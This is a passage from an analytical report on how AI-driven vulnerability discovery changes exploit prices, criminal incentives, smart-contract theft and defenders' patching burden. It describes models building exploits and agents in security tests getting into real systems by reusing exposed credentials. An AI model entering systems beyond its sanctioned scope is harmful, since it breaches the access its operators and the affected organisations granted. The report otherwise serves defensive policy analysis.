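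She thinks half-days are still worth money but add risks for the buyer. A rival may already own the same exploit. The researcher may have found it with another company's model, so it may not stay secret. Some customers may also believe they can now produce all the exploits they need. She expects supply to swing between surplus and shortage, depending on the target and on which models are available.

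An exploit that is likely to stop working sooner sells for less, even if it costs just as much to build. Suppose an agency values access to a certain phone at $200,000 a month. An exploit that lasts twelve months on average is worth up to $2.4 million to the agency. One that lasts three months is worth up to $600,000, so the price could fall by 75 percent. Radware's *When Machines Find What Humans Missed for Decades* similarly predicts that governments will get less value from expensive exploits that they can no longer stockpile.

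#### What criminals advertise

d'Antoine describes what she expects without giving prices. BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, collected data by examining adverts for zero-day exploits on underground sites from January to October 2026. Microsoft's products accounted for 32 percent of the offers and WordPress for 15 percent, as reported by Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*. Some sales closed in under six hours.

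Many of the adverts offer flaws in the same software in which AI finds flaws cheaply. All but one of the WordPress offers appear to concern add-ons rather than the core, and some sellers bundled flaws together. One advert covered five flaws in a single plugin, and another covered seven across several plugins. Sellers may bundle flaws because they cost little to find or because each is hard to sell alone, and BI.ZONE's data isn't enough to tell which.

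CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77 percent of the advertised vulnerabilities had no public description. This is only weak evidence against the half-day. Flaws that AI can easily find should soon become public, but those advertised in October had only weeks to do so, and sellers keep details vague, which makes it hard to match an advert to a later disclosure. Some of the flaws may not exist, since nobody independently confirmed the sellers' claims.

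Other underground prices are just as uncertain. ZeroFox reported that in February a newly registered seller asked $70,000 for an exploit against Cisco's office telephone software without saying whether it was a zero-day. In May, Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) included an $80,000 listing for an exploit against the website software Joomla. Both prices are below the $100,000 that brokers have advertised for Cisco and Joomla exploits. But they are asking prices rather than sale prices, and the exploits may do less than the ones brokers want.

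### Which fall in price would count?

Falling prices can show that AI has made top exploits cheaper to build only if they are prices buyers paid for exploits with the same target, reliability and exclusivity. Prices also fall when exploits stop working sooner, so the best measure is the price per month of working access. In the example above, the agency pays up to $200,000 a month whether the exploit lasts twelve months or three. If sellers began to accept $300,000 for the three-month exploit, access would cost $100,000 a month. Cheaper production would be a likely cause if buyers were still purchasing as many months of access as before. If they were buying fewer, weaker demand could explain the fall.

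Public prices show no such fall. The compilation reports that Operation Zero's owner lowered the $20 million offer to $2.5 million in August 2025, but the $20 million was a marketing announcement, and the headline of the article cited for the reduction is about a new company offering $20 million for tools that can hack any smartphone.

The first evidence may come from the prices of exploit components rather than whole chains. In 2014, Hacking Team paid $95,000 for an exclusive exploit that raised a user's privileges on Windows, and ten years later Crowdfense offered $100,000 for one. Mythos Preview has since built such exploits for about $2,000 each, though it started from Microsoft's patches. If models can do the same with zero-days, many more sellers could supply these exploits, and the $100,000 price would probably fall.

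Outsiders may be slow to learn of a change in broker prices. Zerodium's price list is gone, Operation Zero is under sanctions, and the confirmed payments all date from 2025 or earlier. The next reliable price will probably come from a leak or a trial, years after the sale.

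## What do attackers do when discovery gets cheaper?

Most criminals who break into computers want money, so cheaper discovery changes what they do only if it makes new attacks profitable. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express the value of an attack in one line:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

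An attack is profitable when the income from its victims exceeds the cost of the flaw and the exploit. If each victim brings in $50, an attacker who spends $20,000 on the flaw and the exploit needs 400 victims to break even. If the attacker spends $200, four victims are enough.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues use this condition to explain why criminals have mostly left little-used software alone. An application with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. If an attack reaches 1 percent of users, the small application yields 100 victims and $5,000, which is a loss of $15,000 at the old cost and a gain of $4,800 at the new one. WordPress plugins already seem to be profitable to attack. A validated zero-day there costs $95 to $170, including the cost of checking, so an attacker who makes $50 per website breaks even after two to four websites.

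Attackers also have costs that cheaper discovery doesn't touch. They rent servers, test their programs against antivirus software and arrange to launder the proceeds. The table adds $5,000 for such things to the same example:

| Cost of flaw and exploit | Victims needed, no other fixed costs | Victims needed, $5,000 of other fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 400 | 500 |
| $2,000 | 40 | 140 |
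| $200 | 4 | 104 |
| $20 | 1 | 101 |

With the other costs included, a hundredfold fall in the cost of discovery lowers the break-even point only about fivefold, and a further tenfold fall barely changes it. Attacking an application with 50 potential victims remains unprofitable even if finding its flaws costs nothing.

AI can also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for their return. They treat every victim alike because studying each one would take too much labour. A model can read the files and look for whatever that person would pay most to protect. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried part of this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70 percent of its hits correct. A model found more than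 600, with over 95 percent correct, for roughly $60 to $100. The extra spending pays off if a password is worth more than 40 cents. An attacker who makes more from each victim needs fewer of them, and the cost per vulnerability doesn't measure that change.

The same paper argues that unreliable models are less of a problem for criminals than for honest users, because an attacker whose exploits fail 10 percent of the time loses only 10 percent of the value. This is right about revenue, but an attacker with a 5 percent profit margin would lose money.

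### Smart contracts have a price on both sides

For most software, researchers can only guess an attacker's profit per victim. The exception is smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that hold and move cryptocurrency without anyone approving each payment. Their code is often public, and an attacker who exploits one gets cryptocurrency directly, which has a market price. Researchers can therefore copy the ledger into a simulator, let an agent attack the copy and add up what it would have stolen.

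Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built an agent called A1 and tested it on 36 contracts with known flaws. It succeeded on 63 percent of one benchmark and took a total of $9.33 million in simulation. Each experiment cost between $0.01 and $3.59, according to Slashpage's summary of the paper.

They also calculated when continuously scanning new contracts would be profitable. If one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, an attacker breaks even when the average exploit is worth $6,000, which implies a budget of about $6 per contract. A defender breaks even when the average exploit is worth $60,000. This tenfold gap would be expected if the attacker keeps everything and the defender's reward is a tenth of the money saved.

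Late in 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran such a scan in a project with Anthropic. They started from 9.4 million contracts deployed over six months and kept those that handled an actively traded token, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. That left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 examined each one once, at a total cost of $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

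It found two vulnerable contracts. In one, the developers had forgotten to make the reward calculation function read-only, so every call credited the caller with extra tokens. In the other, anyone could name themselves as the recipient of certain fees. The cost per vulnerable contract was $1,738 and the average exploit brought in $1,847, for an average profit of $109.

The whole scan made a profit of only $218. The first flaw was worth about $2,500 of the $3,694 total, so without it the scan would have lost more than $2,000. With only two successes, the cost per vulnerable contract is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about $480 to $14,000. That cost excludes the work of building the agent. However, the researchers used simple filters, and a real attacker could probably skip more of the contracts unlikely to yield anything. The researchers also found that successive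 Claude models needed about 70 percent fewer tokens per successful exploit. If the cost of the whole scan fell by that much, the same two flaws would yield a profit of about $2,660, twelve times as much.

#### Richer targets, already robbed

The newer studies report far larger sums. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave Anthropic's models up to eight attempts at each of 12 exploits reported in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million, while the next best model took about $20 million. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 past cases. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case.

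| Study | Contracts | Model cost | Simulated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou | 36, known to be vulnerable | $0.01–$3.59 per experiment | $9.33 million |
| Xiao, Killian and colleagues | 2,849, no known flaws | $1.22 per contract | $3,694 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12, already exploited | Not given | $35 million |
| Huang and colleagues | 200, already exploited | $2.39 per case | $57.4 million |

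GPT-5.5 took $287,000 per contract in the past cases, while the scan of unexamined contracts took $1.30 per contract and cost $1.22. Better models can explain only a little of that difference. Somebody had already robbed every contract in the past cases, so the researchers knew that each one had a flaw and held money. A thief scanning today's contracts pays mostly to check contracts that have no flaw, and earlier thieves have emptied many of the flawed ones that held a lot of money. The revenue from the past cases is good evidence of what models can do, but it is not an estimate of what a scan would earn.

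A few exploits also account for most of these totals. In an earlier test by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, two contracts accounted for 92 percent of the $4.6 million that the models took. The researchers found no meaningful link between an exploit's complexity and its revenue, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held. So even a perfect measure of the cost of finding a flaw would be little help in predicting how much an attacker could steal with it.

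Competition cuts the profit further. Four days after the agent found the fee flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A well-meaning outsider rescued the money that the other flaw had put at risk. If two equally fast thieves had each paid $3,476 for the scan, each could have expected to steal about $1,850, less than the scan cost. Cheaper scanning brings in more thieves, but they compete for the same contracts, so theft need not grow as fast as scanning.

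Xiao, Killian and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the economic harm that such abilities could cause more widely. Attacks on ordinary software are harder to profit from, though, because a thief who controls someone's computer still has to turn that control into money.

### Why use a new vulnerability at all?

An attacker who wants to enter a company's network can buy a stolen password, trick an employee with a phishing message or use an N-day on a machine that nobody has updated, so they may not need an undiscovered flaw. They will probably choose whichever route costs least per break-in.

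Suppose stolen logins cost $10 each and one in 20 opens a network worth attacking, so a break-in costs $200. An attacker with a single target has no financial reason to switch to a suitable zero-day until its price falls below $200, so a drop from $20,000 to $2,000 changes nothing. But if the same zero-day opens 50 networks, at $2,000 it costs $40 per network, and an attacker who wants all 50 should already have switched. Falling discovery costs could therefore have no visible effect for a long time and then a sudden one, starting with attackers who target many victims at once.

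According to Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability (Verizon, 2026), up from 20 percent the year before (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*). This was the first time in the study's 19 years that exploited vulnerabilities ranked ahead of stolen credentials (Verizon, 2026). In the latest study, 13 percent of breaches began with stolen or misused credentials (Underhill, 2026, *2026 Verizon DBIR*).

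The dates don't fit well with AI as the cause of this change. The breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), before Mythos Preview or any of the cheap AI searches described earlier. Verizon's researchers mostly blame slow patching. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the average time to patch had grown by almost two weeks, and that phishing was succeeding more often too. Slow patching helps attackers who use N-days, so they have less need for new zero-days.

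The 13 percent also understates the importance of passwords, because it covers only the first step of a breach. Passwork, which sells password software, notes that credential abuse appears at some stage in 39 percent of breaches in the same study. An attacker may get in through a flaw and then use stolen passwords to reach the valuable machines. In that case, a cheaper flaw makes the passwords more useful.

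AI agents also seem to take the easy routes. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of these cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

### New flaws, or old ones faster?

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described what Google believes is the first zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a user enters a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. According to Google, several criminal groups were planning to use the exploit against many victims at once.

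The zero-day worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, so the criminals would have used it with stolen credentials. Such credentials lose much of their value when a second check blocks the login.

Google has high confidence that a model helped to find and exploit the flaw. The exploit script had long explanatory comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score, all typical of a model's writing. These features are strong evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw. Google adds that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which is a kind of flaw that models spot well and fuzzers usually miss.

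SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with the attack. Google thinks its discovery of the plan may also have prevented it. The criminals may have earned nothing from the flaw, and nobody knows what it cost to find.

For several months after that, software companies fixed record numbers of flaws. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), published on 3 November, reported that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

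Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The centre's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes software that lets AI agents run an attack. Security testers originally built such tools to probe their clients' networks. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. Attackers combine the tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. They reportedly used Artex, the most prominent tool, to break into the European Commission in October.

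The NCSC writes that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it has seen. This suggests that attackers are mostly using familiar methods faster and more cheaply.

But attackers can still discover new instances of an old kind of weakness. The NCSC's examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected API, an interface through which programs exchange data. Either might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes. These mistakes are specific to one organisation's systems, so they never appear in a public catalogue of software flaws. Cheap discovery may therefore already be driving these attacks, but the published costs of searching browsers and open-source libraries don't measure it.

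The size of the rise is unclear. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that private security companies see it too. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some can't handle the number of attacks, though not every company agrees. A company's caseload is weak evidence of the total number of attacks, and victims don't always know whether an attacker used AI.

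New kinds of weakness may yet appear. On 1 December, the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved AISI's hardest practice network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the network contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way through.

### Criminals short of money, states short of time

The profit condition applies to criminals who have some skill but limited money and working hours. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues treat money and hours as interchangeable, since a gang can pay for more labour. They expected little benefit for governments, which already had all the resources they needed. But they wrote this in May 2025, when models were clearly worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

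Government hackers have since shown plenty of interest in using AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google thinks managing such a large collection of exploits would be impractical without AI. Groups linked to China asked a model to look for flaws in home routers or experimented with a database of 85,000 past vulnerabilities meant to guide a model's search.

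Much of this work concerns known flaws, and it mainly saves a government time. An agency may have the budget for ten more exploit developers but be unable to find them. XBOW's Chrome exploit chain took six days rather than months. For an agency that needs access before a particular summit or battle, the time saved could matter more than any saving in wages.

Lower costs could also make governments less careful with their exploits. Each use risks exposing the flaw. If replacing an exploit chain costs $1 million and each use has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the expected replacement cost is $50,000 per use. If a replacement costs $50,000, roughly what XBOW's chain may have cost, that falls to $2,500. Governments might then target people they never considered important enough for such an attack. This is speculative, and cheaper replacements don't reduce the other risk of exposure, that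 victims learn who is spying on them.

The need for secrecy also limits which tools a government can use. The NCSC describes the new attack frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, though later ones may be quieter. Detection is a bigger problem for a spy agency with one target than for a gang with thousands. Using a company's model to search for flaws also leaves traces. Google, for example, learned about some of these groups from their prompts. Even so, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, so their methods overlap somewhat.

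The profit condition may be nearly irrelevant for the targets that matter most to governments, because an attacker who wants to be able to switch off a power station doesn't need the attack to make money. Hostile states are behind 75 percent of cyberattacks on UK infrastructure, according to the NCSC's chief executive in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

### What can a cost figure predict?

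A falling cost per exploit is most useful for predicting which software criminals will attack next. Anyone with a rough estimate of the profit per victim can calculate how many victims an attack needs to break even, then list the software that has just become worth attacking.

The number of attacks is much harder to predict. It depends on the price of stolen passwords, the supply of unpatched machines, the number of rival thieves and the difficulty of collecting the money. Cheaper discovery doesn't necessarily change any of these. Criminals have little reason to switch to exploits until an exploit costs less than a break-in with stolen credentials, so forecasters who publish the first cost should publish the second alongside it.

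It is also uncertain when criminals could find vulnerabilities at the published cost, because they may not have the model that the evaluators used. In tests by AISI, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on security tasks. A criminal who relies on downloaded models would therefore reach the published cost some months late. Others may reach it sooner and pay less than list prices. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who automatically cycle through trial accounts to get the best models at little or no cost.

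The clearest sign that cheaper discovery had changed criminals' behaviour would be a series of zero-day attacks on software with only a few thousand users. Such attacks were rarely profitable when a flaw cost $20,000 to find, and stolen passwords or slow patching would not explain them.

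## What do defenders do when discovery gets cheaper?

Defenders can buy the same cheap vulnerability search as attackers. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes discovery as changing from labour-intensive work into something both sides can automate at scale. But the two sides use the flaws they find differently, so the same fall in price may not help them equally.

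A software owner has the source code, the design notes and access to the people who wrote the program. The owner can also search a new version for flaws before anyone outside sees it, and users don't have to install an update for a flaw fixed then. If the code is open source, attackers have it too, and much of this advantage disappears on the day of release. After release, an attacker who has found one usable flaw can stop searching, while the defender has to keep looking, fix every flaw without breaking anything else, and wait for users to install the fixes.

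An attacker needs a chain of flaws to break into well-protected software, so the saying that one flaw is enough is too pessimistic there. If a chain requires a working flaw in each of three layers, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of having one for any given layer, the chance of a full chain is 73 percent. If fixes lower the chance per layer to 50 percent, the chance of a full chain drops to 12.5 percent, even though many flaws remain.

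### Does finding bugs make software safer?

Long before AI, security researchers disagreed about how much fixing a vulnerability helps. In 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one of ten in a program removes a tenth of what an attacker could find, but fixing one of ten thousand makes little difference because the attacker will find another. That year, Dan Geer, then the security chief of the CIA's investment fund, proposed that the US government openly outbid everyone else for vulnerabilities and publish them all. He acknowledged that this makes sense only if they are sparse.

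In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether searching for vulnerabilities is worthwhile. He examined records of discoveries in several operating systems and found no clear evidence that the supply of flaws was shrinking. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts users who are slow to update at risk. Finding a flaw helps only if attackers would otherwise have found it themselves, so the case for searching depends on the rate of rediscovery, the chance that someone else independently finds the same flaw.

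Suppose attackers would do $1 million of damage if they secretly found a flaw, while publishing a fix would lead to $100,000 of damage among users who update late. Finding and fixing the flaw is worthwhile only if attackers would otherwise have more than a 10 percent chance of finding it.

Two studies from 2017 gave estimates on either side of that line. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year, and that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined over 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly from the public records of browsers and Android, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent are rediscovered within a year.

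The difference probably comes from what each study counted. People who stockpile exploits prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, while browser bug trackers cover popular code that many people search, often with similar tools. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet.

### One hundred flaws, two searches

Imagine a program with 100 flaws. The defender's search finds 40 and the attacker's search also finds 40. If the defender fixes all 40, the program still has 60 flaws in every case, but the number the attacker can use depends on the overlap:

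- If both searches find the same 40 flaws, the attacker has none left.
- If the searches are independent, they share about 16, and the attacker has 24 left.
- If they share nothing, the attacker still has all 40.

Now let search get cheaper for both sides, so that each finds a share *p* of the flaws, independently of the other. If the defender fixes a share *f* of what it finds, the attacker is left with 100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*) usable flaws:

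| Share each side finds | Defender fixes all | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |

If defenders fix every vulnerability they find, cheaper search helps attackers at first and later hurts them, with the risk highest when each side finds 50 percent of the vulnerabilities. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, cheaper search always helps attackers. A falling cost per finding can therefore be good or bad news, depending on the share of their findings that defenders fix.

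A head start helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and defenders get a better model first and find half of them, while attackers still find 10 percent. If the defenders fix everything they find, attackers have about five usable flaws, compared with nine without the head start. If they fix one in eight, the head start hardly matters, and attackers have 9.4 usable flaws instead of 9.9.

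AI could push overlap in either direction. Many people now run the same few models, which should make rediscovery more common. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), the founder and lead developer of the download tool curl, blames duplicate reports on people running the same tools. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that hired testers checked 97 serious findings from an Anthropic scanner and found that 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings. That 11 percent isn't comparable with the yearly rates from 2017, partly because the scanner may have duplicated some of its own reports.

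Other evidence from curl suggests that different searchers still find different vulnerabilities. In May 2026, Stenberg announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found one vulnerability in curl. AISLE (2026) reports that many other searches followed and led to 18 published vulnerabilities in one release, a record for the project. AISLE sells the system that found six of them, but the total of 18 doesn't depend on whose system was best. A defender who trusted one search by the strongest model would have missed most of what attackers could have found with the other tools.

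### Firefox's fixes and everyone else's backlog

Firefox comes close to the case in which the defender fixes everything. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview, compared with 22 found by Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed in Firefox 148. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and wrote that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla added that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This is encouraging, but a twelvefold rise from one model to the next hardly suggests that Firefox is running out of vulnerabilities to find.

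In the same month, Carlini and colleagues reported that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found elsewhere. The comparison is a little unfair, because that search was only weeks old and people had to check serious findings before reporting them to maintainers. By late May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its searches with partners, provided a better measure. It estimates that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects and that maintainers had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company concluded that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than on how fast anyone can find them.

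The totals since then support that conclusion. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the figures from Anthropic's dashboard in May, and the November figures come from the same dashboard:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reports | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

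Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. At that patching rate, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years, even with no new reports. Outside reviewers had checked only 17 percent of the candidates, so there is an even longer queue of unchecked candidates behind the backlog.

The patch count is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, using Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, so 217 is probably too low. Anthropic's count of 629 may be slightly high, since it includes any patch that lands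 after Anthropic sends a report, even if something else prompted the fix. On either count, maintainers had fixed less than 2 percent of the candidates.

Companies that search their own code report far larger numbers. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and open-source scanning added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Anthropic based the totals on a survey of some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times as large.

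Outsiders can't check the total of 129,000 flaws, and it doesn't show how many the partners have fixed. VulnCheck has matched only 442 public catalogue entries to Anthropic. Part of the gap is expected, because a flaw in a company's private systems never gets a public entry. Attackers have used two of the 442, perhaps because the flaws were of little use to them or because defenders fixed them in time. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic would not release the details, a complaint that applies even more strongly to the later total of 129,000.

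### What the flood of published flaws shows

Defenders' searches also add vulnerabilities to the public catalogue. It gained 48,185 in 2025, according to Trend Micro (2026). In June 2026, an international association of security response teams expected about 66,000 for the year, and Help Net Security attributed most of the increase to AI tools. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the 2026 count had passed 100,000 by 18 November.

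Some of this growth has causes other than better searching. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) attributed nearly all of the unexpected rise through April to two organisations that were scaling up. Epoch AI adds that more people may have become interested in looking for bugs. Trend Micro notes that the share of critical vulnerabilities has roughly halved. If the total doubled over the same period, the number of critical vulnerabilities stayed about the same.

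Attackers are nevertheless exploiting more vulnerabilities. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of two thirds in the monthly rate (Greig 2026, *Google*). The share of published vulnerabilities that were exploited fell only from about one in 380 to one in 431, so exploitation grew nearly as fast as publication. The researchers attribute most of the rise to N-days, which fits Rescorla's worry about published fixes.

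### Who does the checking?

The dollar cost of finding a vulnerability leaves out the work maintainers do once they receive the report. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes a security team of seven that handled three or four reports a week. Assessing one took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. During one stretch of October 2026, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October. If each report took four hours of work in total, the load rose from 12–16 hours a week to 40 hours a day, enough to occupy five people full time.

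Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, finds these reports typically accurate, though far too long, whereas those of earlier years were mostly worthless. He explains that his team can't ignore a real flaw just because AI found it, since that would leave users exposed and some of the maintainers sell support contracts that promise secure releases. Curl can't refuse to list minor vulnerabilities either, because someone else can get them listed through the catalogue's appeals process.

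Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends a project the model's findings without human review, so the project bears the cost of checking them, and Anthropic's costs don't include it. After curl signed up, a free scan in November led to a first email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that his team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. They found that three weren't bugs at all, and that one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. At four hours per report and $150 an hour, checking all 45 would cost $27,000, which is $5,400 per vulnerability, or about $660 per real problem if the ordinary bugs are counted too.

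The hired testers who checked the scanner's findings accepted a much larger share, 85 of 97. But they reviewed only findings of high or critical severity, while the model rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low. curl is also unusually well checked, and its team had recently adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

Maintainers and models disagree about severity in general. Among the findings in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 percent, according to Garrity. The contractors Anthropic hired in the spring had agreed with Claude far more often. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings probably deserve more weight, but they also have a reason to prefer ratings that mean less work.

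Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that keep up with serious reports. Staying out gives a project limited protection from further reports. Stenberg thinks that if curl hadn't asked for the scan, someone else would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately.

### What have defenders tried?

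curl's own response was to give up some secrecy. Since 26 October, it has handled reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess them and write the fix. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix ships. He also hopes that outsiders will catch incomplete fixes earlier. Whenever curl announces a set of fixes, people with AI tools immediately search for similar mistakes nearby, so each round of repairs produces more reports. Other projects have cut or closed their bounties, which discourages some reports but doesn't repair anything.

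AI-written patches are the most obvious remedy, and their record is mixed. According to DARPA, the systems in the AIxCC contest patched 43 of the 54 flaws they found, or 80 percent. (SecurityPal (2026) gives 68 percent, which is the share of all 63 planted flaws.) In its May update, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this to the companies repairing their own code, which meant they didn't have to go through volunteers and a disclosure process.

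At curl, a few of the scanner's proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Patches can also introduce new security risks. The Hacker News cites tests by the security company Veracode in which about 44 percent of AI code-generation tasks introduced one. Not all of those tasks were patches, so the figure suggests only that somebody has to review AI-written patches.

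Even perfect patches would leave curl's team with much of the work of handling vulnerability reports. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. If assessment takes four hours and the fix takes one, instant patches would reduce the work by a fifth. A tool that reliably recognised bugs that pose no security risk would save more, but Stenberg finds current models weak at this. A working exploit helps because an engineer can verify it at once. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that it's "basically job done" when a report includes one.

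Large companies have responded by releasing more fixes, faster. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But patches protect users only once they are installed, and the Verizon study of breaches found that patching had already become slower before this increase. A company that receives five times as many updates may well take longer to install each one.

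Paying for the work is another approach. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a fund of $35 million in credits for using Claude, after $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. The balance between credits and cash seems wrong for the problem. In November, about 31,600 of Anthropic's candidate vulnerabilities were still waiting for human review. At four hours each and $150 an hour, reviewing them would cost $19 million, nearly five times the donations. Credits can fund more searching, and perhaps drafting patches or sorting reports, but they can't pay volunteers for their time.

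The most lasting remedy may be to stop introducing certain flaws. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of the memory errors that AI searches have concentrated on. Google's security team reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that such errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 percent in about six years, mainly because programmers wrote new code in safe languages without rewriting the old code. This worked because the number of flaws in old code tended to fall over time.

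Programmers can switch off a safe language's protection where code has to deal directly with hardware. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that Mythos Preview found in such a section of a program that keeps cloud customers' machines apart. An attacker could use the flaw to crash the host machine, but the model couldn't turn it into a working exploit. Logic errors, such as faulty login checks, remain possible in any language.

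### Who gains in the long run?

Anthropic expects defenders to win eventually. Carlini and colleagues compare AI with fuzzing, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which is now a standard part of defence. They expect defenders to use their resources more efficiently and to fix bugs before new code ships. They also warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous" in any case. Holley was more confident, writing that defenders have a chance to win "decisively" (TechRepublic, *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026).

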